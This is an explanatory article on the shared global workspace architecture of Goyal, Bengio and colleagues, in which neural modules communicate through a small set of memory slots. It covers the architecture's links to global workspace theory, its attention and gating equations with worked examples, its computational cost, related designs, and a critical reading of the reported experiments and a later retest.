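# The Shared Global Workspace of Goyal, Bengio and Others: A Limited Channel Between Neural Modules

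## Why neural modules might need a shared workspace

The shared global workspace is a design for artificial neural networks in which the parts of a network, called modules, exchange information through one small common memory. The modules compete to write to the memory, and all of them then read from it. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) proposed this design in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* to replace the usual arrangement, in which every module reads directly from every other module. The idea comes from global workspace theory (GWT), a psychological theory of consciousness, but the paper's aim is to make networks learn better.

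Eight of the paper's ten authors had posts at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They were Anirudh Goyal (listed first), Aniket Didolkar, Alex Lamb, Kartikeya Badola, Nan Rosemary Ke, Nasim Rahaman, Jonathan Binas and Yoshua Bengio (listed last). The other two were Charles Blundell of DeepMind and Michael Mozer of Google Brain. The group posted the paper in March 2021, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, lists it among its oral presentations for 2022.

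### How modules exchange information without a workspace

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a video frame, into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In many older designs, one long vector held everything the network had worked out so far. A modular network divides this information among modules, each with its own state. The 2021 paper also calls these modules "specialists".

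Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, gave an arithmetical reason for splitting a network's state. Suppose the world contains *k* independent processes. A network with a single state can keep them fully apart only if a fraction (*k* − 1)/*k* of its internal connections have a weight of exactly zero. With ten processes, that is 90 per cent. Ordinary training rarely produces so many zeros because, as Lamb, He and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms*, a network can fit its training data well without them. The network then mixes the processes together, and a change in one can disrupt what the network has learned about the others.

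Separate modules avoid the mixing, but most tasks still require them to exchange information. The networks discussed here do this through key-value attention. A sending module computes two vectors from its state: a key, which serves as a label, and a value, which is the content. A receiving module computes a third vector, the query, which represents what is relevant to it. The network scores how well the query matches each key and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The receiving module then gets the weighted average of the values. If the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the result is close to the first value, and if they are equal, it is an even blend.

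The weights in this procedure vary smoothly with the numbers that produce them, so ordinary training can adjust what each module attends to. The procedure also selects information by its content, so a module can take information from different sources at different moments.

The Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, uses key-value attention at every layer. It keeps one vector for each position in its input, such as a word or a small patch of an image, so each position counts as a module. It compares every position's query with the keys of all the positions. The computation needed for this pairwise communication grows with the square of the number of modules.

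Besides the Transformer, Goyal and colleagues modify several networks with more explicit modules. RIMs (recurrent independent mechanisms), from the 2019 paper, are modules in a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step. They compete for the input at each step, and only the few that match it best update their states. TIMs (Transformers with independent mechanisms), by Lamb and colleagues, divide the vector at each position of a Transformer into several mechanisms with separate parameters, which compete over how much each can update. SCOFF, from *Object Files and Schemata* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020), gives each object that the network tracks its own module, called an "object file", and stores the rules of behaviour separately. In Pac-Man, for example, each ghost has its own object file, but the ghosts share two sets of rules, one for normal ghosts and one for scared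 ones.

Each of these designs ends with its modules exchanging information directly. An active RIM reads from all the other RIMs, the mechanisms in a TIM attend to one another, and an object file queries every other object file. The shared workspace replaces that step. Goyal, Lamb and Bengio co-wrote all four papers, so they were revising their own work. Lamb and colleagues had already tried to limit communication by deliberately making the attention between mechanisms small, because they wanted only a little high-level information to pass. But none of the earlier designs had a common place for that information.

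### An alert in a moving car

Goyal and colleagues use driving to illustrate the need for a shared workspace. One module monitors the car's position relative to the lines on the road, and another adjusts the steering. Other modules produce alerts, for instance about a loud sound, a critical intersection coming up, a car too close in front or a child in the street.

Different modules detect the child and turn the wheel, so an alert is useful only if it reaches other modules. The module that has to respond is also not fixed in advance. The driver may be steering or fiddling with the radio, and a danger signal from hearing or sight has to interrupt either activity.

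Pairwise communication can carry such a signal, since every module can read from every other one. But a module has to learn which keys deserve weight and what to do with the values behind them, and it can learn this only from situations that came up in training. Goyal and colleagues imagine a rough thud under the wheels, of a kind the system has never encountered. If all modules read from one workspace and already respond to alerts there, a signal that something new has happened could be enough to override the routine. Modules that have learned to communicate only in pairs may fail to coordinate in such an unfamiliar situation.

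Goyal and his co-authors add that pairwise communication doesn't require the messages to share one form of representation. This objection fits RIMs better than SCOFF or Transformers. In RIMs, each module has its own parameters for producing the keys and values it offers to the others, so the modules could well drift towards different formats. In SCOFF, all object files use the same parameters for communication, as do all positions within a Transformer layer, so their formats have a good deal in common from the start. The car is only an illustration, as the authors ran no driving experiment.

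### Global workspace theory

The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory (GWT) in 1988 to explain how conscious events in the brain differ from unconscious ones. From 1998, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version of the theory. Dehaene still defends that version in *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux* (2026).

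The theory begins with the many specialised processes that a brain runs unconsciously and in parallel, such as recognising faces or keeping track of where things are. These processes can get surprisingly far on their own. Dehaene and Naccache's *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five and answered with one hand or the other. Just before each number, the experimenters flashed another one, masked so that nobody consciously saw it. When people had to answer "larger" with the right hand, a hidden number above five sped up right-hand answers, and brain measurements picked up activity in the motor cortex before the visible response. The hidden number had therefore been processed all the way from sight to movement without the person's awareness.

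On this theory, such processes need the workspace to make a result available to all the others, but its capacity is tiny. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, estimate that a conscious moment contains one to four unrelated items and that a broadcast lasts roughly a tenth to a fifth of a second. Items therefore have to compete for entry, and both the strength of a stimulus and attention affect which ones get in. Dehaene explains the attentional blink this way, for example. While one briefly shown item occupies the workspace, people often fail to see a second item that follows it.

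The winning content then goes to every receiver. Baars and colleagues compare this broadcast to a fire alarm. The alarm has to reach a whole community because, as in the car example, nobody can know beforehand exactly who will need to respond. Each receiver then interprets it according to local conditions.

VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, warn that "attention" means different things in the brain and in a Transformer. In the brain, attention determines which information a person consciously perceives and which the brain discards. In a Transformer, it is a match between queries and keys, and it runs at every position in every layer whether or not there is a bottleneck.

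Apart from the word "conscious", everything in this outline so far is a claim about how a mind is organised. A reader could accept all of it and still doubt that it explains experience. In their summary, Dehaene and Naccache first describe the modular processes and the long-distance neurons that make information widely available. They then postulate, as a separate step, that this availability is what we experience as a conscious state. Dehaene stands by the postulate and applies it to machines. He too uses the example of a car: the driver suddenly notices that the low-fuel light is on, while the car, which switched the light on, is aware of nothing. He attributes this difference to how each system processes information, so he thinks a machine could in principle have what the car lacks. Others do not accept the postulate, and Baars and colleagues concede that attempts to explain subjective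 qualities remain in dispute.

Goyal and colleagues adopt GWT's claim about organisation. They describe the theory's key claim without mentioning consciousness, as a shared representation that any specialist can modify and that is broadcast to all of them, with limits on writing to keep it coherent. Bengio (2021), in the July lecture *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, showed a blunter draft page that called the theory's claim about conscious contents "not particularly relevant to our work". The same passage of the published paper omits this remark, but it fits the research. Goyal and colleagues measure how well networks perform on tasks and how the modules divide the work, and do not claim to have built a conscious system.

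Bengio's own interest went further. The lecture's stated aims include formalising and testing the functions that researchers attribute to consciousness, and giving learning machines the same advantages. These aims still concern what consciousness is useful for. A network could gain those advantages, and whether it has any experience would remain an open question.

### Why a narrow channel might help learning

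Copying the brain's small conscious capacity seems odd at first, and one of Bengio's slides includes the question "Why a bottleneck?" Baars and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained why this capacity is so limited. They suggested that the limit may be a drawback of global access in brains, since two broadcasts at once would interfere with each other. An engineer has no obvious reason to accept this limit, because a computer's memory can have as many entries as the hardware allows.

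Goyal and colleagues argue that the workspace's limited capacity helps the network learn, first of all by forcing it to select information. In one of their tasks, a network has to tell whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle. The image is divided into 256 patches, many of them empty, while the workspace has only eight slots, each holding a single vector. Information about empty patches takes up room that could hold information about the dots. Because training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, the network should gradually favour patches that contain dots. Goyal and colleagues expect the same pressure to make each module specialise in its own part of the problem.

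The limit should also produce a common representation. All modules read from the same few slots, so whatever a module writes there has to be in a form the others can use, even if it uses a different form internally. Programmers could design the common form by hand, but Goyal and colleagues train all the modules together and expect it to emerge. VanRullen and Kanai had earlier proposed taking networks already trained for separate jobs, such as vision and language, and then training a workspace to translate between them, but they reported no experiments.

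The design also rests on a deeper assumption about the world rather than about brains. According to the paper, the restriction on what modules can write comes from "the form of the joint distribution between high-level concepts", meaning that each abstract fact depends on only a few others. Bengio's example is the sentence "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", which mentions very few things but predicts the outcome well. If most useful knowledge is like this, a channel that carries a few items at a time loses little, and it steers the network towards the dependencies that hold up in new situations.

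The benefit therefore depends on the task. A narrow channel should help when the right answer depends on a few relevant items, but it should discard details the network needs when the answer depends on many at once. If, as the hypothesis holds, limited capacity makes the modules select and specialise, then enlarging the workspace past some point should make the network perform worse. If the limit were only a drawback of shared access, adding slots should do no harm.

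## How modules write to the workspace and read from it

A network with a shared workspace processes its input in stages, which are layers in a Transformer and time steps in a recurrent network. At every stage the modules write to the workspace, read from it and update their own states. Goyal and colleagues use key-value attention for both writing and reading. In pairwise communication, modules supply the queries as well as the keys and values, whereas here the workspace always supplies either the queries or the keys and values.

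The network has *nₛ* modules, and the state of module *k* is a vector *hₖ*. Stacking all the states as rows gives a matrix *R*. The workspace has *nₘ* slots, where slot *j* holds a vector *mⱼ*, and stacking the slots gives a matrix *M*.

Before the first stage, the network turns its input into starting states for the modules, by whatever method the underlying architecture uses.

### The write step

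To write, the network takes queries from the slots, and keys and values from the modules:

*Q* = *M U₁*,  *K* = *R U₂*,  *V* = *R U₃*

*C* = softmax(*Q Kᵀ* / √*d*) *V*

The network learns the matrices *U₁*, *U₂* and *U₃* in training and uses them to convert slot contents into queries (*Q*) and module states into keys (*K*) and values (*V*). Multiplying *Q* by *Kᵀ*, which is *K* with its rows and columns swapped, gives one score for every pairing of a slot with a module. Dividing the scores by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a key, stops them from growing just because the vectors are long. Softmax then converts each slot's scores into weights. A module with score *s* gets a weight of exp(*s*) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the modules' scores for that slot. Each row of *C* is the new material available to one slot.

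For example, four modules writing to one slot might have scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.11 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, about 11.58, gives weights of about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. If the modules' values are the single numbers 10, 0, 4 and 4, the slot receives 0.64 × 10 + 0.23 × 0 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.03 × 4, or about 6.9.

This is soft competition. A module can gain weight only if others lose it, but every module keeps some weight. In top-*k* competition, only the *k* modules with the highest scores write, and softmax divides the weight among them. With *k* = 2, the same scores give the top two modules weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the slot receives about 7.3, unaffected by the other two modules.

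Goyal and colleagues took the top-k version from *Sparse Attentive Backtracking* (2018), a method by which a recurrent network attends to one or a very few of its past states. They describe it as a hybrid of hard and soft selection, because each module is either admitted or excluded, but the admitted modules contribute to the slot in different proportions. In a video-tracking task with ten positions, they let five write. When there are several slots, each has its own scores, but Goyal and colleagues refer to a single set of selected modules per stage and don't explain how the scores combine to produce it.

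In practice the network runs several of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and joins the results. A slot can therefore take one part of its new contents mainly from one module and another part mainly from a different one. The network uses four heads in the triangle task.

Under either kind of competition the weights add up to one, so the modules always send something forward, even if none of them contains useful information. Goyal and colleagues deal with this in a separate operation after the competition. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a later design, a language model with a built-in workspace. Its modules compete to send one packet of 640 numbers per round, and the competition itself includes a null option.

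### Input and forget gates

That operation decides how much of *C* enters the workspace and how much of the old contents stays. It follows Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues (2018), in *Relational recurrent neural networks*, who gave a recurrent network a memory made of slots that attend to one another. In the workspace version, the formulas are:

*x̄* = average over all modules of relu(*xᵢ G₁*)

*B* = *x̄* + tanh(*Mₜ₋₁*)

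*I* = sigmoid(*B G₂*),  *F* = sigmoid(*B G₃*)

*Mₜ* = *I* × tanh(*C*) + *F* × *Mₜ₋₁*

Here *xᵢ* is the input to module *i*, and *Mₜ₋₁* and *Mₜ* are the workspace before and after the write. *G₁*, *G₂* and *G₃* are learned matrices. The function relu replaces negative numbers with zero, tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and sigmoid does the same for the range from 0 to 1. *B* is an intermediate result that combines the current input with the old contents. *I* is the input gate and *F* is the forget gate. Despite its name, a forget gate close to 1 means that the slot keeps its old contents. The multiplication sign means multiplying matrices entry by entry.

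Tanh would map both 6.9 and 7.3 from the example to almost exactly 1, so values a tenth as large show the effect of the gates more clearly. The slot's input is then 0.69, which tanh turns into about 0.60. If the old content is 0.2, the input gate is 0.5 and the forget gate is 0.8, the new content is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46. With an input gate near 0 and a forget gate near 1, the slot would stay almost unchanged whatever input it received from the modules.

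The average *x̄* covers all the modules, so under top-k competition, a module that isn't selected to write can still affect how much the slots keep, but not what the selected modules write. The average is the same for every slot, so the gates of two slots differ only because their old contents differ.

### The broadcast

Reading reverses the roles. Now the modules supply the queries, and the updated slots supply the keys and values:

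*qₖ* = *hₖ W₁*,  *κⱼ* = *mⱼ W₂*,  *vⱼ* = *mⱼ W₃*

*aₖⱼ* = softmax over the slots of (*qₖ* · *κⱼ* / √*d*)

*hₖ* ← *hₖ* + Σⱼ *aₖⱼ vⱼ*

*W₁*, *W₂* and *W₃* are another set of learned matrices, *qₖ* is the query of module *k*, and *κⱼ* and *vⱼ* are the key and value of slot *j*. The dot stands for the dot product of two vectors, which gives one score. The weight *aₖⱼ* is the share of its message that module *k* takes from slot *j*. In the last line, Σⱼ adds up the contributions of all the slots to form the message. The arrow means that the module's old state plus this message becomes its new state, so reading from the workspace does not erase what the module already held.

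Two modules can read the same workspace at the same moment and receive different messages. Suppose the workspace has two slots, with values 5 and 1. One module has state 1, and its query gives the slots scores of 2 and 0. These scores become weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the module receives about 4.5 and its state becomes 5.5. Another module has state 3, and its query gives the slots scores of 0 and 1. Its weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so it receives about 2.1 and its state becomes 5.1.

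"Broadcast" therefore has a looser meaning here than in the fire-alarm comparison, because every module has access to every slot but draws its own mixture. The exception is a workspace with a single slot, which Goyal and colleagues also tried. Softmax over one score always gives a weight of 1, so every module receives the same message whatever its query. The language model in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* is closer to this case, because it sends the same packet to every module. Each module then combines the packet with its private state to form queries to its own memory, so differences between modules in how they use the packet arise only after delivery.

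At the end of the stage, each module processes its new state on its own. In a Transformer, this step is the ordinary feedforward layer, a small network that processes each position separately. In a recurrent network, it is one step of a standard recurrent unit, which blends new information into an existing state.

### Layers in a Transformer, time steps in RIMs

In the Transformer version, the workspace replaces the attention between positions, and every position is a candidate to write to it at every layer. The network for the triangle task has four layers, so it writes to the workspace and reads from it four times for each picture.

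With RIMs, the stages follow the input in time, for example one per video frame. Algorithm 1 in Goyal and colleagues' appendix keeps the RIMs' own round of selection and places it before the write:

1. An image-processing network converts the frame into a set of vectors and attaches to each one a code for its position in the picture.
2. Each module matches a query from its previous state against the frame, and the best matches become active, as in the original RIMs.
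3. Only the active modules write to the workspace.
4. All the modules, active or not, read from it.

To affect the contents of the workspace slots, a module may have to match the input well enough to become active and then receive enough attention weight from the slots.

In the original RIMs, Goyal and colleagues let only the active modules read from others, reasoning that a module unrelated to the current input need not change. With the workspace, the last step can also carry an alert to a module that the current frame did not activate, as the driving example requires. But an active module can no longer read directly from an inactive one, which might be storing useful context. Inactive modules do not write to the workspace, so their context is available to others only if a slot still holds it from an earlier stage.

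Algorithm 1 differs from the general formulas in two further ways. An active module writes the information it has just picked out of the frame, whereas in the general version it writes from its whole state. The old slots also compete with the active modules. In the example with four modules, an old slot with a score of 2 would take a weight of 0.39, and the strongest module's weight would fall from 0.64 to 0.39. Old contents can then survive by gaining weight in the competition or by passing the forget gate.

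For tasks such as writing text, Goyal and colleagues also keep a separate version of the workspace for each position in the sequence. In these tasks, an autoregressive network predicts each element from the ones before it, but in training it usually processes the whole sequence at once. A single workspace for all positions would let information about later words leak into the predictions of earlier ones.

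Goyal and colleagues work out the details for TIMs in Algorithm 2, where the modules are the mechanisms into which the network divides the vector at each position. In Lamb and colleagues' original design, TIMs share information first between positions and then between mechanisms. The workspace replaces only the second step, so ordinary attention still carries information between positions, such as words or pixels.

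### Combinations and changing filters

Goyal and colleagues claim two advantages for sending information through slots. One is that a message can reflect an interaction among more than two modules. In pairwise attention, the value a module receives from another depends only on the sender, and the receiver adds these values together. A slot mixes information from several modules before any module reads it, so its key and value both depend on the mixture. In the car, a slot might combine information about a child in the street with the car's current speed, and the braking module could respond to that combination within a single stage.

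This advantage is a matter of degree. A Transformer can build the same kind of combination over two rounds of pairwise attention, since each position already contains a mixture after the first round. Goyal and colleagues accept that repeated attention can simulate these interactions, but they argue that nothing then forces the messages into a common representation. They also ran a Transformer with doubled attention as a comparison.

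The other advantage is that slots persist. A slot's query depends on its contents, so the information it receives at one stage affects which modules it weights most heavily at the next. Suppose two modules have keys (2, 0) and (0, 2), and ignore the division by √*d*. A slot with the query (1, 0) gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If its new contents change the query to (0, 1), the weights swap, although neither module has changed. In the triangle task, a slot that has stored information about one cluster of dots could in this way give more weight to another cluster at the next layer.

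The filter can adapt only after the first write to the workspace. Before then, the workspace contains no information about the particular picture, so the starting queries don't either. In a four-layer network, three of the four writes therefore use a filter that depends on earlier writes. A recurrent network processing a long video makes many more such writes.

### The cost of communication

Pairwise communication needs a score for each module paired with each module, or *nₛ*² scores. The workspace needs *nₛ* × *nₘ* scores for writing and the same number for reading. For a fixed number of slots, the number of workspace scores grows in proportion to the number of modules.

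In the triangle task, not counting one extra position that the network uses for its answer, pairwise communication among the 256 patches requires 256 × 256 = 65,536 scores per layer and head. A workspace with eight slots requires 2,048 scores for writing and 2,048 for reading, or 4,096 in total, which is a sixteenth as many. If the image were twice as wide and twice as high, pairwise communication would require 1,048,576 scores and the workspace 16,384, a sixty-fourth as many.

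The saving disappears when there are few modules. The workspace needs fewer scores only if the slots number less than half the modules. This condition fails in several of the paper's own set-ups:

| Set-up | Modules | Slots | Pairwise scores | Workspace scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle images | 256 | 8 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Video tracking | 10 | 8 | 100 | 160 |
| RIMs, listed settings | 6 | 4 | 36 | 48 |
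| TIMs, at each position | 4 | 2 | 16 | 16 |

These counts are for the case where every module writes, and they leave out the old slots as competitors. They also cover only the attention scores, not the rest of the network's computation. But they show that saving computation can't be the reason for using a workspace with six RIMs.

The workspace can also lose its computational saving in autoregressive tasks. If each of 256 positions had its own eight-slot workspace, which took input from that position and all earlier ones, writing alone would require 263,168 attention scores when calculated directly. Pairwise attention restricted to the same positions requires 32,896. TIMs avoid this extra computation by confining each workspace to one position, but they keep the attention between positions, which still requires computation that grows with the square of the sequence length.

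The number of slots is also an imperfect guide to how narrow the channel is, because slots can be long. *Associative Transformer* (Sun, Ochiai and colleagues, 2023) describes the design as having fewer than ten slots, each as long as an input vector. With vectors of 256 numbers, the positions in the triangle task hold 65,536 numbers in total and eight such slots hold 2,048, a 32-fold reduction. But in the TIMs that generate images, the two slots hold 320 numbers, twice as many as the four mechanisms at a position. The language version has the same ratio, with 2,048 numbers in the slots and 1,024 in the mechanisms. Any advantage the workspace has in those two cases is therefore very unlikely to come from limited capacity.

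### Set Transformer and Perceiver

Other architectures had also begun to pass information through a small set of vectors. The closest precedent is *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which was designed for collections whose order does not matter, such as a cloud of points to sort into clusters. One of its building blocks contains a few learned vectors called inducing points. These query the whole input to form a short summary, and each element of the input then queries the summary. For a cloud of points on a plane, the inducing points might settle into something like a grid, so that the network can compare the points indirectly through the nearest grid points.

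This is very nearly a write followed by a broadcast, and its cost also grows in proportion to the size of the input. But the block then discards its summary, and the next block starts again from its own inducing points, which are fixed after training. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) therefore calls inducing points a form of static model memory. A shared workspace would work in much the same way if it had no gates and returned to fixed, learned contents at every layer. The main things Goyal and colleagues add to this mechanism are persistence and the option of top-k competition.

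*Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021), posted in the same month as the workspace paper, describes a related design. It keeps an array of vectors, called latents, that repeatedly queries the input. For ImageNet photographs, it uses 512 latents to read 50,176 pixels. Each reading requires about 25.7 million attention scores, whereas comparing every pixel with every other would require 2.5 billion. Between readings, the latents exchange information through many layers, and the amount of computation in these layers does not depend on the size of the picture.

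Perceiver's latents persist, and the information they already hold affects what they read from the image next. But nothing is written back to the pixels, which stay fixed, and the network averages the final latents to produce its answer. In the workspace design, the modules keep states of their own, and each one changes in response to the broadcast. This difference matters for whether either system counts as a global workspace. It also affects how much computation extra layers require, since each additional layer of the workspace design must process all the modules again, while an additional layer of latents does not process the input.

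Sun and colleagues later built a workspace whose slots persist from one training batch to the next. It has up to 128 short slots, typically of 32 numbers each, and patches from a whole batch of images go through a single top-k competition. In one set-up, 512 patches win from a pool of about 32,800. The slots change slowly during training and stay fixed during testing. They accumulate what is common to many images, whereas the slots of Goyal and colleagues keep changing in response to the particular image or video the network is processing.

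## What the experiments found, and how a later retest compares

Goyal and colleagues tested the workspace by building it into existing networks and comparing each with the original. They reported scores for some tasks but only learning curves for the triangle task, the questions about shapes and the language task, so readers have to estimate those gains from the plots.

### Transformers on pictures and video

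In the tests on Transformers, the main baseline was an ordinary Transformer that reuses one set of weights at every layer. The other baselines were a larger Transformer with separate weights for each layer, a sparse Transformer (in which each position attends to only some of the others), and Set Transformer.

In the triangle task, the networks were trained on 50,000 pictures and tested on 10,000 new ones. The workspace version learned much faster than the ordinary Transformer and ended up more accurate. It also beat Set Transformer by a wide margin. Set Transformer passes its information through a few vectors too, so a narrow channel alone evidently doesn't produce the gain.

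Sort-of-CLEVR is a set of simple pictures, each containing six coloured circles and squares, with questions about them. Some questions concern a single object, such as whether the green one is on the left, and others are relational, such as which shape is closest to the red object. Goyal and colleagues report faster learning and higher accuracy on both types, and they credit the limited workspace, since each question involves only a few objects. That explanation fits less well for the relational question of how many objects have the same shape as the blue one, because a network can't answer it without checking all six.

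CATER is a harder test that uses video. Objects slide around a six-by-six grid, sometimes covering one another, and the network has to identify which of the 36 cells contains a yellow ball, the "snitch", when the video ends. Top-1 accuracy is the share of videos in which the network ranks the correct cell first, and top-5 accuracy is the share in which it ranks that cell among the first five.

| Network | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
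|---|---|---|
| Set Transformer | 65.3 | 83.6 |
| Sparse Transformer | 70.6 | 87.33 |
| Transformer | 70.83 ± 0.44 | 87.8 |
| Transformer, separate weights per layer | 70.17 ± 0.31 | 88.33 |
| Workspace, top-k competition | 71.07 ± 0.04 | 88.6 |
| Workspace, soft competition | 71.33 ± 0.34 | 88.3 |

Goyal and colleagues take these results to confirm their hypothesis, but the top-1 gain over the ordinary Transformer is only 0.50 points with soft competition and 0.24 with top-k. The reported spread of the Transformer's score is 0.44. On top-5 accuracy, the Transformer with separate weights ties with one workspace version and is 0.27 points behind the other. The workspace versions have a large lead only over Set Transformer.

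It's also hard to see how a bottleneck could have caused the gain. Each video has about 300 frames. Goyal and colleagues kept every sixth frame and grouped the resulting 50 into ten stacks of five, so the Transformer had only ten positions to connect. The workspace had eight slots, nearly as many. Top-k competition was more restrictive than soft competition because it let only five of the ten positions write, yet its top-1 accuracy was slightly lower.

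*Learning What and Where* (2022) reports that a different system, Loci, had reached 90.7 per cent top-1 accuracy on the same task by May 2022, much higher than any of these scores. Loci differs from these Transformers in too many ways for its result to settle whether a workspace is better than pairwise attention, but the result does show that they left much room for improvement on the task.

### Bouncing balls and the best number of slots

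The most direct test of limited capacity uses SCOFF, the network with a separate object file for each object it tracks. SCOFF predicts the next frame in a video of balls bouncing in a box. Goyal and colleagues gave it a workspace and varied the number of slots.

They measured how well the network kept the balls apart with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). This index is based on how often the network correctly groups or separates a pair of pixels, corrected for chance agreement. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0. They also measured the average squared error of the predictions, where lower is better.

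| Slots | Object separation (ARI) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

With five slots, the error falls by more than half. Goyal and colleagues cite the drop in performance at ten slots as support for a limited channel, and their hypothesis does predict such a drop.

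But the workspace with two slots did worse than no workspace on both measures. The results therefore favour a workspace of about five to eight slots on this task, rather than simply a small one. Someone building such a network would have to find the best size by trial, and choosing too few or too many slots would lose most or all of the benefit.

The table also doesn't show why ten slots did so badly. The extra capacity may have hurt, or the extra slots may have made the network harder to train. Goyal and colleagues could have separated these explanations by keeping five slots and making each one longer, but they report no such test. The number of balls may also matter. Their appendix describes versions of the task with three, four, or six to eight balls, and the table doesn't specify which version it covers. If there were four balls, five slots would be enough for one per ball and one for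 the background, so the best number of slots might reflect the number of things in the scene.

Evidence from language models is less favourable to a tight limit. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes an experiment from the same year that added a workspace to language models after their initial training. The workspace improved their reasoning. Selecting fewer components preserved much of the performance of a full broadcast, and the main benefit of this narrower channel was that it required less computation.

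Goyal and colleagues also ran a bouncing-ball test with RIMs. The networks received ten frames and then predicted the next 35 without further input. RIMs with a workspace made smaller errors than ordinary RIMs, a standard recurrent network and the slot memory of Santoro and colleagues, from which the workspace takes its gates. The advantage grew with the number of balls and with how far ahead the networks predicted. The comparison with the slot memory suggests that gated memory alone doesn't explain the result.

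### Handwritten digits, Atari games and language

Goyal and colleagues tested TIMs on a different task, generating pictures of four handwritten digits side by side, one pixel at a time. The digits are chosen independently, so a network could sensibly divide the picture among its mechanisms. The test loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct pixels a higher probability, was 0.000058 for an ordinary Transformer, 0.000050 for TIMs and 0.000042 for TIMs with a workspace. The three networks had roughly similar numbers of parameters (learned weights), between 1 and 1.8 million. Goyal and colleagues give no spread for these losses, and they report each network's best test loss during training, which makes all three look somewhat better than they should.

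They also mapped which mechanism was active at each pixel. In the original TIMs, one mechanism was active everywhere. With the workspace, one concentrated on the digits, another on the background between them and a third on the background above and below. The maps cover only four pictures, but they show the kind of specialisation the design was supposed to produce.

Limited capacity is an unlikely cause, though, because the slots in this network are so large. In Algorithm 2, the workspace version of TIMs also lets only the highest-scoring mechanisms at each position update themselves. That rule could sharpen the division of labour however the mechanisms communicate.

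Goyal and colleagues trained RIMs on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps and then on one of twelve others for another 10 million. Across the 36 pairs, the workspace version scored a median of 13 per cent higher than the ordinary version on the first game and 11 per cent higher on the second.

Goyal and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that carries over to the second game without disrupting what the network learned in the first. The ratios alone can't show that, because a network that learns every game somewhat better would also score higher on both. Separating the two explanations requires scores for the second game without any training on the first.

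The language test had the networks predict the next word in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 103 million words and punctuation marks. TIMs with a workspace did better than plain TIMs, and the best version used top-k competition, with two of four mechanisms writing to the workspace. But Goyal and colleagues say that TIMs perform poorly on this dataset, and they include no ordinary Transformer for comparison. The workspace made up for some of the TIMs' weakness, but without that comparison it is unknown whether the result was competitive even in 2021.

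### Resetting the workspace and doubling attention

Goyal and colleagues returned to Sort-of-CLEVR to find out which features of the workspace matter. They used ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a network and retrain it.

In one ablation, they reset the workspace to its starting contents at every layer, and the network learned much more slowly. This is fairly good evidence that persistence helps, because the slots, the competition and the broadcast all remain in place. But with each reset, the slots lose their stored information, their queries can no longer adapt to the picture, and the forget gate has nothing from earlier layers to keep. The experiment doesn't show which of these losses slowed learning.

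The Transformer with doubled attention, which applies pairwise attention twice in each layer, performed significantly worse than the workspace, so extra attention is not a substitute on this task. The reason may be that this network has no common representation, as Goyal and colleagues argue, but it also lacks slots, gates, persistence and a capacity limit, any of which could explain the difference.

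They also ran a network with both a workspace and pairwise attention, and the workspace alone did better. This result is more interesting for the capacity claim, because it suggests that restoring the unrestricted channel hurt performance. A more decisive ablation would have given the workspace as many slots as there were positions and changed nothing else.

### The retest in *Associative Transformer*

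Sun and colleagues presented their own workspace design in *Associative Transformer*, first posted in September 2023 and published in final form at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) in June 2025. They also rebuilt the workspace of Goyal and colleagues, which they call "Coordination", and compared it with Vision Transformers (ViTs), ordinary Transformers that read a picture as a sequence of patches.

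Besides triangles, the networks classified small photographs into 10 categories (CIFAR-10) or 100 (CIFAR-100). The table gives Sun and colleagues' results as percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs. "Workspace" means Goyal and colleagues' design.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Triangles | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace, 4 layers, shared weights | 2.2 | 91.66 | 75.31 | 43.90 | 70.29 |
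| Workspace, 8 layers, shared weights | 2.2 | 86.28 | 74.50 | 40.69 | 67.16 |
| Workspace, 4 layers, separate weights | 8.4 | 72.53 | 78.51 | 48.59 | 66.54 |
| Workspace, 8 layers, separate weights | 16.6 | 81.78 | 72.49 | 51.70 | 68.66 |
| Set Transformer | 2.2 | 60.31 | 73.42 | 40.19 | 57.97 |
| ViT-Small | 14.9 | 99.47 | 79.53 | 53.19 | 77.40 |
| ViT-Base | 85.7 | 99.63 | 83.82 | 57.92 | 80.46 |
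| Associative Transformer, small | 15.8 | 99.47 | 83.34 | 56.30 | 79.70 |

The surprising result is on the triangles task, which the original paper used to showcase limited capacity. In the retest, the workspace scored almost eight points below ViT-Small. The smallest workspace had about a seventh of ViT-Small's parameters, so that comparison is uneven. But the largest workspace was slightly bigger than ViT-Small and still scored lower on all three tasks, so unequal size can't be the whole explanation.

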